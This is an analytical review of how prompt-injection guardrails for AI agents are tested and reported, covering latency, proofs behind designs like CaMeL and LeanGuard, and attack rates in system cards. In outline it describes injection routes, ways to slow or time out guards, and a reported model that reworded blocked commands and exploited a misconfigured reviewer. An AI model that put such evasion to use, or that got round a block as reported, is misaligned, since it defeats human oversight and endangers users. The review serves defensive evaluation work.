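Waiting times rise long before a machine reaches that limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals and check times, the average time from request to verdict is:

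time on an idle machine / (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

| Machine busy | Average time for a check that takes 0.5 s on an idle machine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 s |
| 50% | 1.0 s |
| 80% | 2.5 s |
| 90% | 5.0 s |
| 95% | 10.0 s |

Real systems differ from this model, especially if they process several checks together, but their delays typically also rise sharply near full load. A guardrail that adds half a second on an idle machine could therefore add ten seconds during the busiest hour of the day.

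Security researchers made such errors long before guardrails for language models existed. Van der Kouwe and colleagues listed 22 benchmarking errors, mostly in measuring speed, and looked for them in 50 papers on computer defenses from leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015. The average paper contained five of the errors, and only one paper had none. Two people read every paper independently and rarely disagreed. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and think most of the errors would be easy to avoid.

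Several errors on their list are easy to make when measuring guardrails. These include timing one operation and presenting the result as the overhead of the whole system, and giving only percentages. Some papers leave out the hardware or the software versions, so nobody can repeat the test. Others give an average without showing how much the results varied.

Some papers also miscalculate slowdown by dividing the added time by the total time with the defense instead of the time without it. If a task takes 5 seconds without a defense and 20 seconds with it, the slowdown is 300%, but these papers would report 75%.

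Averaging ratios causes a less obvious problem, because the result depends on which time we divide by. Suppose a guardrail doubles the time for one task and halves it for another. Dividing the guarded time by the unguarded time gives ratios of 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 1.25, so the agent seems to take 25% longer with the guardrail. If we divide the unguarded time by the guarded time, the average is again 1.25, and the agent seems to take 25% longer without it. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product and here equals 1 whichever way we divide.

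### Delay under attack

A test made up mostly of attacks can make a guardrail look faster than it is for ordinary users. When an input guardrail blocks a request, the agent's model doesn't run, so the response comes back early. In the jailbreak tests of Wang and colleagues, some input guardrails shortened the response time for this reason. The time saving is real, but it applies only to blocked requests.

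A guardrail can also make an agent faster under attack by saving the time it would have spent on the attacker's task. In AgentDojo's Travel suite under attack, the agent took 15.7 seconds per task without a defense and 12.6 seconds with Progent. Without an attack, Progent made the agent slightly slower.

False alarms can create the same illusion on harmless tasks. Suppose an unguarded agent completes 52% of customer requests, as one did on τ-bench, and spends an average of 60 seconds on each request. A guardrail that stops most tasks early might cut that average to 30 seconds but also reduce the completion rate to 7%. The total time spent per completed request would then rise from 115 seconds to almost 430. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting separate times for harmless tasks that the agent completed, harmless tasks that the guardrail stopped, and attacks.

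Attacks can also make a guardrail slower. The AgentDojo totals of Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the Sanitizer's extra time per run with two different models, assuming 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one:

| Model | Extra time without an attack | Extra time with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2 s | 15.7 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4 s | 37.4 s |

With Qwen3-32B, the extra delay was four times as long under attack as on harmless tasks, even though these were standard attacks that nobody had designed to waste time. The totals don't show why. The model may have written more when it found something suspicious, or the agent may have taken more steps. Measuring only harmless tasks would have badly underestimated this model's delay under attack.

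An attacker can also try to slow the guardrail down. Crafted content can increase a reasoning guard's delay up to 148-fold, so the worst case matters as well as the average. At that rate, a half-second check would take 74 seconds. One planted document could then hold up an agent and, on a shared server, delay other users' checks.

Attackers can also slow down a guardrail that checks selectively. CausalArmor is fast on harmless tasks because it rarely calls its sanitizer, but anyone who can plant suspicious text can trigger those calls. Its delay in an inbox full of attacks could therefore be much longer than the delay measured on harmless tasks.

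Developers can limit the damage by capping the input length, the number of tokens the guard can write, and the number of retries. Tool-Guard allows at most three validation attempts for the same tool call, so with four model calls per attempt, one tool call can trigger at most 12 model calls. A time limit on each check also works, but a check that exceeds the limit fails. If the guardrail is fail-open, an attacker who can make a check time out can get an action through without fooling the guard. If it is fail-closed, the same attacker can stop the user's work.

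## When can a mitigation be called complete?

A developer who writes that a guardrail "fully mitigates" prompt injection may be making any of four claims, which differ in strength and in the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No attack succeeded on a test set | the attacks, the judge and the results | every other attack |
| Attacks succeed at less than a stated rate for a stated attacker | enough independent cases for a confidence bound, and the attacker's knowledge and budget | other attackers, and rare successes |
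| A class of action cannot happen under stated assumptions | a proof, and checks that the running system meets the assumptions | harm that needs no such action, and false assumptions |
| The threat is gone | evidence about every route to every kind of harm | nothing |

No test can show that the threat is gone, because a test covers only the attacks someone thought of. A proof can also cover attacks nobody has tried, but only for the actions and under the assumptions specified in it.

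Papers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that their guardrails achieve "perfect security" on four benchmarks, although the Sanitizer's attack success rate (ASR) on one of them, Agent Security Bench, is 16.33%. They explain that several of the benchmark's attack tools do something harmless, so there is no reason for the Sanitizer to flag them. That may be right, but then their claim of "perfect security" uses a different definition of an attack from the benchmark's.

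### Does every path go through a check?

A proof that an agent cannot make a forbidden payment is useless if the agent can reach the bank without passing the check. The necessary property is called complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists as a design principle. It says that a system should check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

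For an agent, this means listing the paths an attack can take and the checks that run on each. The table does this for the December bill and three common guardrails.

| Attack path | Classifier on tool results | Policy on tool calls | Filter on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result: the bill contains a planted instruction | checks the bill | checks any call that follows | checks any reply that follows |
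| Memory: the agent stored planted text last week | no check | checks any call that follows | checks any reply that follows |
| Tool arguments: a payment names the attacker's account | no check | checks the payment | no check |
| Reply text: the agent tells the user to pay a false account | no check | no check | checks the reply |

A developer who installs only the classifier and the policy leaves the agent's reply to the user unguarded. The agent then can't pay the thief, but it can persuade the user to do so. An attacker would therefore target the reply, even if both guardrails were perfect.

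Complete mediation only ensures that a check runs. The check can still inspect the wrong thing or make the wrong decision. Ma and Schmid point out that a check on arguments has nothing to inspect when a tool takes no arguments, even if calling the tool does damage.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that had an attack success rate of zero in the AgentDojo results, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works and proposes an extension. Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

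1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tool that reads the channel.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
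5. Before the message goes out, a policy function looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never receives it. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and whether the attack succeeds then depends on the policy.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, proves that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its example, the policy requires a trusted subject and body before the agent may send an email, while the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The theorem therefore guarantees that an injection can't alter the subject or body, but it doesn't guarantee who receives them.

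A stricter policy could also require a trusted recipient, but it would block the legitimate message to Bob, whose address appears only in the channel, just as a strict payment policy would block the December bill. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) argue that CaMeL fails many tasks because it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest a basic check for reading open data, a confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

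Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, also list harms that CaMeL doesn't address. CaMeL assumes the user's request is safe, although a user may paste in text from a stranger. It doesn't inspect the final reply, so a summary can pass a planted instruction on to a person. It can also leak private data indirectly. For example, if the number of web requests depends on a secret number, anyone who counts the requests can learn the secret number.

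Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. They can't naturally express a rule such as "close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing", because no single call breaks it. CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program runs. It maps every order in which the program's steps could happen, then uses a standard verification tool to search the map for violations. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could stop or continue at any point. This simplification may make it reject some safe programs, but doesn't hide violations inside loops.

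### SecureClaw keeps the model away from data and actions

Ma and Schmid designed SecureClaw for cases where an attacker controls everything the agent's model does. In their main example, the agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments.

1. **Read.** A trusted program called the gateway stores the invoice. It gives the model a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date.
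2. **Plan.** The model works from the summary. It can pass the reference number on but can't use it to open the invoice.
3. **Preview.** The model proposes to send the invoice to a certain address. The gateway adds the user's identity, the session and other details, and a policy engine approves or denies that exact request.
4. **Commit.** Another trusted program, the executor, has the only access to the email system. It verifies that the approval matches the request, is recent and hasn't served before. Only then does it fetch the invoice and send it.

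The approval matches only one request because the gateway calculates a code from all the details:

code = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, complete request)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that produces a code nobody can feasibly predict without the key. If a hijacked model changes the recipient after approval, the executor calculates a different code and refuses to send.

SecureClaw deliberately lets the model see a summary. Fixed rules keep at most eight fields or items at each level of a record, cut each text field to 512 characters, and replace email addresses and account numbers with placeholders. SecureClaw limits what a manipulated model can do, but it doesn't prevent manipulation, because a short planted instruction may still reach the model through the summary.

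Ma and Schmid prove that no external action can happen without an approval for that exact request. The proof assumes that every interface for external actions goes through the executor and that nobody has compromised the gateway, the policy engine or the executor. It also assumes reasonably accurate clocks and a record of used approvals that survives a crash. A separate proof about private data applies to the version of the design without summaries, and assumes that the gateway can recognise which fields are private.

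With the same agent model, SecureClaw allowed 0 of 2,000 attacks to succeed on Agent Security Bench and 4 of 629 on AgentDojo. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.64% (95% interval 0.17% to 1.62%), compared with 31.48% for the undefended agent. Benign utility fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

None of the four successful attacks contradicts the proof, because each used an action that the policy allowed. In three, the policy didn't tie the action tightly enough to the right person, account or context. In the fourth, an allowed change affected the wrong object. Ma and Schmid state that they don't guarantee that an allowed action is what the user wanted. If they had published only the Agent Security Bench result, readers could easily have mistaken the guarantee about approvals for one about attacks.

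Their test on AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data, had a similar result. Data leaked in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios (3.2%), compared with 94% without a defense, and 15 of the 16 leaks were in the final reply. A smaller experiment shows why controlling actions is not enough to protect data, since blocking an email can't undo a leak that began when the model read the secret. With the executor in place but no reference numbers, secrets reached other agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases, compared with none of 24 in the full system.

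Ma and Schmid also attacked the executor directly with forged, altered and reused approvals. The executor denied all 25 bad requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones. These results are useful evidence that the code behaves as the proof assumes, although the designers wrote the attacks themselves.

### LeanGuard proves that its checks follow the policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and verify the program that makes the decisions. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. In their example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker plants text in a tool result to make the agent charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card.

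1. The model proposes the exchange as an ordinary tool call.
2. LeanGuard looks up the order, the customer and the card in the shop's database, along with its own log of earlier events. Text in tool results doesn't count as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has agreed achieves nothing.
3. It applies the policy to these facts and denies the call, because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed.
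4. It can tell the agent which rule failed. The agent then asks the customer and tries again.
5. When LeanGuard allows a call, it logs the call before the tool runs. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the agent can't automatically pay again.

A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the decision combines them:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no rule hits an error

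The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule prohibits refunds on orders marked as suspicious, and the mark is missing from the database because of a fault. A carelessly written program would treat the order as not suspicious and allow the refund, while LeanGuard denies it. Rules can also refer to past actions, for example by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it.

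Sankar and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any history, the program allows a call exactly when the formal meaning of the policy allows it. The proof assumes that the database facts are accurate and that every call with consequences goes through LeanGuard. It doesn't establish that the policy is the right one.

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with five Qwen models. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it, they carried out none, and task success was 70.9% instead of 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero holds by construction. LeanGuard's own rules define which calls are forbidden, so a policy that permitted everything would also result in zero forbidden calls.

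A language-model judge that applied the benchmark's full written policy instead found a violation in 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 runs flagged with LeanGuard in place. The judge was wrong about some of them, but others broke requirements missing from the formal policy, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early. In a few, the record of the customer's consent was wrong.

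The second benchmark, DTap, contains attacks. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 57.9% of runs without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it, and indirect injection in 22.3% and 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read records, and none to change anything. This is what happened in six of the seven domains:

| Domain | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, LeanGuard | Direct attacks succeeding, no guard | Direct attacks succeeding, LeanGuard |
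|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attack succeeded, but the agent also completed no harmless tasks. In travel, for example, it couldn't make a fraudulent booking because it wasn't allowed to book anything. Across all seven domains, including file systems, which had no direct attacks, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues rightly describe the 0.0% attack success rate as an upper limit on the protection, since a policy that allowed honest bookings would also have to recognise dishonest ones.

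Telecom provides the best evidence that LeanGuard can stop attacks without blocking harmless tasks. Harmless telecom tasks rarely require changes, so the read-only setting did not hinder them. The medical result is partly an accident, because LeanGuard denied the step that registers a patient and most later steps then failed. Without the medical domain, the success rate fell from 60.2% to 24.3% for harmless tasks and from 59.9% to 2.5% for direct attacks. These rates also exclude runs that ended without a verdict, which were 14% of the runs with LeanGuard and 10% of those without.

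The proof does not cover what the agent tells the user. An attack succeeded despite LeanGuard in 289 runs. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these runs, and no call at all in 158 of them. The harm came from the agent's messages to the user, such as a wrong bill amount, a false company policy, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for card details under a pretext.

Sankar and colleagues separately count the customer-service and travel attacks whose success depends only on the reply. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and in 30.2% (130 of 430) with it, even though the theorem held in every run.

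### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

A filter on replies covers the path that LeanGuard leaves open, but only for harms the filter can recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that guards secrets. An automated attacker tried to extract three made-up credentials from a chatbot's hidden instructions, revising its attempts over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks.

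Five single defenses, four in the prompt and one that screened the user's messages, failed between rounds 39 and 277. The filter worked differently. Ordinary application code searched each reply for text from the hidden instructions and blocked the reply if it found any. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, alone or combined with the other defenses. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would be 30,000, so the total may refer to each of the two set-ups.)

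If the 15,000 attacks were independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 0.02%. They weren't, because each campaign built on its own earlier attempts. Counting the six campaigns as six tests gives a bound of 39%. But neither number is very informative about a fixed rule. If the code blocks every reply that contains a password, no reply that gets through will contain that exact password, provided the code has no bugs and runs every time.

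The judge in the study could hardly have found a leak that the filter had missed, because both looked for exact copies. The judge searched for the secrets, the chatbot's name, and runs of seven or more words from the instructions, while the filter searched for text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded or encoded.

The filter therefore ensures only that no reply contains an exact copy of certain text that the developer knew in advance. It doesn't stop the model from revealing a secret in another form, and an attacker may infer from a blocked reply that the model was about to disclose something. The study used no tools or planted documents, so it didn't test whether a secret could leak through a tool argument. Such a filter also couldn't catch a manipulated diagnosis, because no list of forbidden phrases defines one.

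Within those limits, this is a good control and takes few resources to run. Deep and colleagues' advice to keep secrets out of prompts altogether is even better, because a model can't reveal a password it has never received. They also recommend their company's testing service, and that recommendation is best weighed separately from the results.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated". The article advises security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" it.

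Prompt injection can be compared with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form that expects ordinary data. Developers removed the cause with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database can't run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. Detectors, training and markers around untrusted text can make an attack less likely to work, but they only approximate that separation.

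OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes a similar view of the company's own product. It compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its browser agent, and one of the planted emails this produced made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The post also describes firm guarantees as "challenging". These admissions are more credible because OpenAI sells the product, though they also lower what customers can expect.

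Opinion doesn't seem to have changed much since. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

CaMeL, SecureClaw and LeanGuard are consistent with these statements, because their guarantees don't depend on the agent's model resisting manipulation. David C recommends this approach and cites the original CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on it. The article advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and repeats the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt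 injection* (2026) also advises limiting the damage from a successful manipulation, since classifiers usually miss the most developed attacks.

The two positions differ mainly over how much useful work an agent can do within such limits. An agent that pays only vendors on file, up to a fixed amount, can have a strong guarantee and still be useful. A browser agent is much harder to restrict, because its users want it to handle sites and tasks that nobody listed in advance. If the user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the plan is meant to come from untrusted text, so CaMeL's separation no longer fits the task.

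The pessimistic position also falls short of a proof of impossibility, because David C argues from how current language models work, and a future model might separate instructions from data. Even such a model would not stop a fraudster who changes only the account number on the December bill, because that bill contains no planted instruction.

### When the policy is wrong, the guard is down or the system changes

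Proofs usually take the policy as given, so the guarantee includes any mistakes in it. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their rules for τ²-bench and then corrected them by hand. The final 45 rules took 583 lines of code for 43 tools and still left out some of the benchmark's requirements. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules if each tool has its own policy function. Another risk is that a language model can loosen Progent's policy during a task, though Progent withstood the one small adaptive test of this weakness.

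A policy can also fail by being too strict. On τ²-bench, 158 of LeanGuard's denials came from a rule against modifying the same order twice, which was stricter than the benchmark's own rule. Such a mistake doesn't weaken the security claim, but it gives operators a reason to add exceptions, and each exception changes what the proof covers.

SecureClaw and LeanGuard are fail-closed, so their guarantees hold during an outage. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connects it to the shop's systems. A fail-open guard's guarantee holds only while the guard is working, so a guard that is available 99.9% of the time leaves the agent unprotected for almost nine hours a year. Part of a guard can also be idle without any fault, as in the hybrid guardrail of Quincozes and colleagues, which never called its language model.

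Later changes can break complete mediation even if no one changes the guard. If a developer adds a refund tool a month after the security review, a policy that lists forbidden actions will let the new tool through, while one that lists permitted actions will block it until someone writes a rule for it. LeanGuard takes the second approach. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half of these were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything.

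Listing permitted actions doesn't help if an existing tool changes its behaviour but keeps its name. After an update, a tool that used to read a customer's record might start sending a copy to an outside service. The old rule would still describe it as read-only, and the proof would still succeed. Ma and Schmid therefore recommend keeping an inventory of every interface that can act on the outside world and auditing the descriptions of the data.

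An approval can also become outdated when the facts it was based on change. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. SecureClaw includes the policy version and the affected object's version in each approved request, so an approval no longer matches once either changes. LeanGuard accepts a customer's confirmation only once, and only for the exact action and data the customer saw.

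Replacing an agent's language model affects some claims about mitigation but not others. SecureClaw's ASR on Agent Security Bench stayed at zero with five model versions, as it should when the limit is enforced outside the model, while task completion ranged from 83.6% to 94.2%. Harm in the agent's replies depends much more on the model. With the same LeanGuard policy, reply-only attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen model and 48.3% on a larger one. A team that replaces its model can still rely on the proof about actions, but it has to measure the risk from replies again.

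## What do developers publish, and what should a report contain?

AI developers publish most of their security results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model failed on 0.21% of queries in an automated test of indirect prompt injection. In a second test, attacks chosen by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios when allowed 15 attempts at each. In a third, none of 16,600 malicious emails hijacked an agent built on the model. These results are compatible because the first rate is per query, the second is per scenario after repeated attempts, and the third comes from only 100 inboxes.

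### What the published tests cover

The table includes tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two of the Anthropic results come from summaries of Anthropic's system cards by the blog SuperAlign and the web agency Digital Applied (2026). The Google result is from the agent-swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues. *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of office tasks from PromptArmor, a security company and not the guardrail of the same name. "Dots" are OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email and other connected apps.

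| Agent or model | Cases | Attempts per case | Attacks | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | automated | not compared | 0.21% of queries | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 15 | static | on | 8.5% | Gray Swan with OpenAI |
| Dots, full inbox | 100 inboxes | 166 emails | written in advance | not compared | 0 | OpenAI |
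| Dots, one email at a time | 100 chains | about 26 | adaptive | not compared | 0 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | probably 14 | 200 | automated | off, then on | 78.6%, then 57.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | – | 200 | adaptive | – | 0.41% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 320 queries | adaptive | off | 34% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierBreach* | 42 or 210 | 5 | static | – | 7.6% | PromptArmor |

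Opus 4.6 is the only entry with results both with and without safeguards. Its percentages would fit an attacker succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. A difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance. SuperAlign also lists a coding test, but no attack succeeded in either condition, so the test can't show whether the safeguards help. In the computer-use test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate after 200 attempts.

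Digital Applied's 0.41% figure for Fable 5 could be the share of scenarios the attacker broke within 200 attempts, or the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The first would mean the agent is extremely robust. The second would mean that an attacker with 200 attempts would break about 56% of scenarios, if the attempts were independent.

The number of cases in *FrontierBreach* also affects its margins of error. Every rate on its leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, and the label "k=5" could mean either 42 scenarios with five runs each or 210 scenarios with five attempts each. The published margin for GPT-6 Astra is ±3.8 points, about right for 210 independent tests. If there were 42 scenarios and the five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the margin would be about ±8 points. Either way, the gap between Astra's 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% is too small to rank the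 two models.

A tester's commercial interest can also influence which results it emphasises. PromptArmor sells AI risk assessments and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. Developers prefer to show low rates. In the summary of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A buyer also needs to know the actual attack success rate, because the best model on a benchmark may still be easy to hijack.

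### What 99.99% and 97.13% measure

In October 2026, news reports put the robustness of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, at 99.99% against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect prompt injection. A Chinese report, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, attributes the scores to OpenAI's card. The original document is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October.

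OpenAI's September card explains the two tests. The direct test, which OpenAI calls "instruction hierarchy", measures whether a user can override instructions from the developer or the system. Both tests use attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and report the "defender success rate averaged per defender query". The defender is the model under attack, so GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87% of queries in the indirect test.

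The denominator is therefore the number of queries, not the number of users, scenarios or real emails. If an attacker needed 35 queries to break each scenario and then stopped, the model would score 97.1% for resisting 34 of every 35 queries, even though the attacker broke every scenario. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 2.87% per query would give an attacker a 44% chance of success within 20 queries. The September card doesn't state the number of queries, so its percentages aren't enough to calculate a confidence bound.

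For jailbreaks, the same card uses a stricter measure. The model gets credit for a case only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI plots the result for different values of n. A plot like this for prompt injection would be much more useful to a security team than a per-query average.

Failure rates are easier to compare than scores close to 100%. In the indirect test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of queries and Astra on 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% is only about a quarter lower than its predecessor's, assuming the test didn't change between September and October. For the direct test, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05%. An increase of 0.04 percentage points in the score, from 99.95% to 99.99%, means roughly a fivefold drop in failures.

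Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, emphasises the 2.86-point gap between the direct and indirect injection scores and describes injections as getting through that gap. But the two tests use different attacks, so the difference between their scores has no clear meaning. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should instead consider the 2.87% failure rate on the indirect test and how many queries an attacker would get.

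OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public competition of Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks. Half the prompts in the jailbreak tests came from an attacker not used in training, but the card mentions no such precaution for the injection tests. Astra's 0.21% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's methods. Gray Swan's attacks came from another source, although the 8.5% is also higher because the test allows 15 attempts.

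### No successes in 16,600 emails

OpenAI ran its full-inbox test on dots 100 times. Each run delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written using information about the agent's task, tools and rules for asking the user. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If they were independent, the upper bound on their success rate would be 0.02%. But the 166 attacks in each run went to the same agent, and the first few may have made it more likely to resist the rest. If we count runs instead, up to 3.0% of such inboxes could contain a successful attack.

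A third of the emails in this test were malicious, far more than in most real inboxes. In the second test, which avoids this problem, GPT-Red revised one email at a time based on the agent's responses, and each version went to an agent with no memory of earlier versions. None of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. These attempts form 100 chains, so the bound on the success rate is again 3.0%, for an attacker who gets about 26 attempts.

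Human red-teamers also attacked dots and found that it needed stricter rules on disclosing sensitive information and asking for confirmation. OpenAI changed those rules and reports that this solved the problem in the scenarios it retested. It also acknowledges "known vulnerabilities", but considers them acceptable because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. The card has no counts for the manual tests, so a reader can't combine them with the two results of zero.

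The full-inbox test could also have measured false positives. It contained 33,400 harmless emails, enough to detect quite rare mistakes, but OpenAI doesn't report how the agent handled them.

### What the cards reveal about guardrails

Most of these results describe an agent's model, or a model together with unnamed safeguards. OpenAI's card also reports separate tests of Auto-review, an output guardrail in which a second model checks certain commands before they run. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer permitted, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user allowed it. OpenAI made 30 such cases in each of six categories, such as destructive actions and financial commitments, and measured how many Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review denied them.

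The design is sensible because it measures both missed attacks and unnecessary denials. But with only 30 cases per category, Auto-review could reject all of them and still miss up to 9.5% of similar actions. OpenAI presents the results in charts, without exact counts in the text. The denial rate on unedited requests only approximates the false positive rate, since some denials may have been justified.

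Another test measures what an agent does after Auto-review blocks it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, almost always by attempting a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the guardrail. Astra never tried to get around the block. This matters for guardrail reports because a block stops only one attempt, so an agent that keeps rewording a dangerous command may eventually get it through, even if the guardrail catches 90% of versions.

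The card gives less detail about overhead. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The card doesn't specify how much computing this takes or how long users wait for it.

Developers sometimes report false positives for other kinds of safeguard. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra's protections against dangerous biology requests. They blocked 82.9% of the requests they were meant to block, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than its predecessor in security-related coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. Developers could report false positives for injection guardrails in the same way.

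### What official bodies recommend

CAISI argues that security tests have to "constantly evolve and adapt". For example, OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, according to its card, because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. CAISI also recommends comparing models under attack to help organisations choose between them.

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking are also a good model for reporting, with held-out tasks, repeated attempts and separate results for each goal. A vendor can list what its guardrail doesn't check, to help customers manage the residual risk that the NCSC warns of.

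### A one-page report

The template below covers the measures from the earlier sections. The last column describes Guard X, a guardrail that uses a small classifier to check tool results. Guard X and all its results are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example: Guard X |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and paths | the harm in question, the paths the guardrail checks, and those it doesn't | Payments triggered by instructions in emails or files. Checks every tool result, but not stored memory, tool arguments or replies |
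| Version and threshold | exact versions of the guardrail, the agent's model and the attack set; how the developer set the threshold | Guard X 2.1, model and attacks as of 1 November 2026. Blocks above a score of 0.80, fixed on separate data before the test |
| Tester | who wrote the attacks, ran the test and paid for it | An outside laboratory, paid by the vendor |
| Static attacks | runs, unique cases, and successes with and without the guardrail | 600 independent cases, one run each. 0 successes with the guardrail, 420 without |
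| Upper bound | confidence level and what one test is | 95%, one-sided: 0.5% of all cases, 0.7% of those that succeed without the guardrail |
| Adaptive attacks | scenarios, the attacker's knowledge, and successes at several budgets | 80 scenarios. The attacker knows the design but sees only whether each attack worked. Broken within 10 queries: 1; within 50: 4; within 150: 7 |
| Judge | share of known successes recognised; share of known failures counted as successes | 118 of 120; 1 of 200. A person confirmed the 7 adaptive successes |
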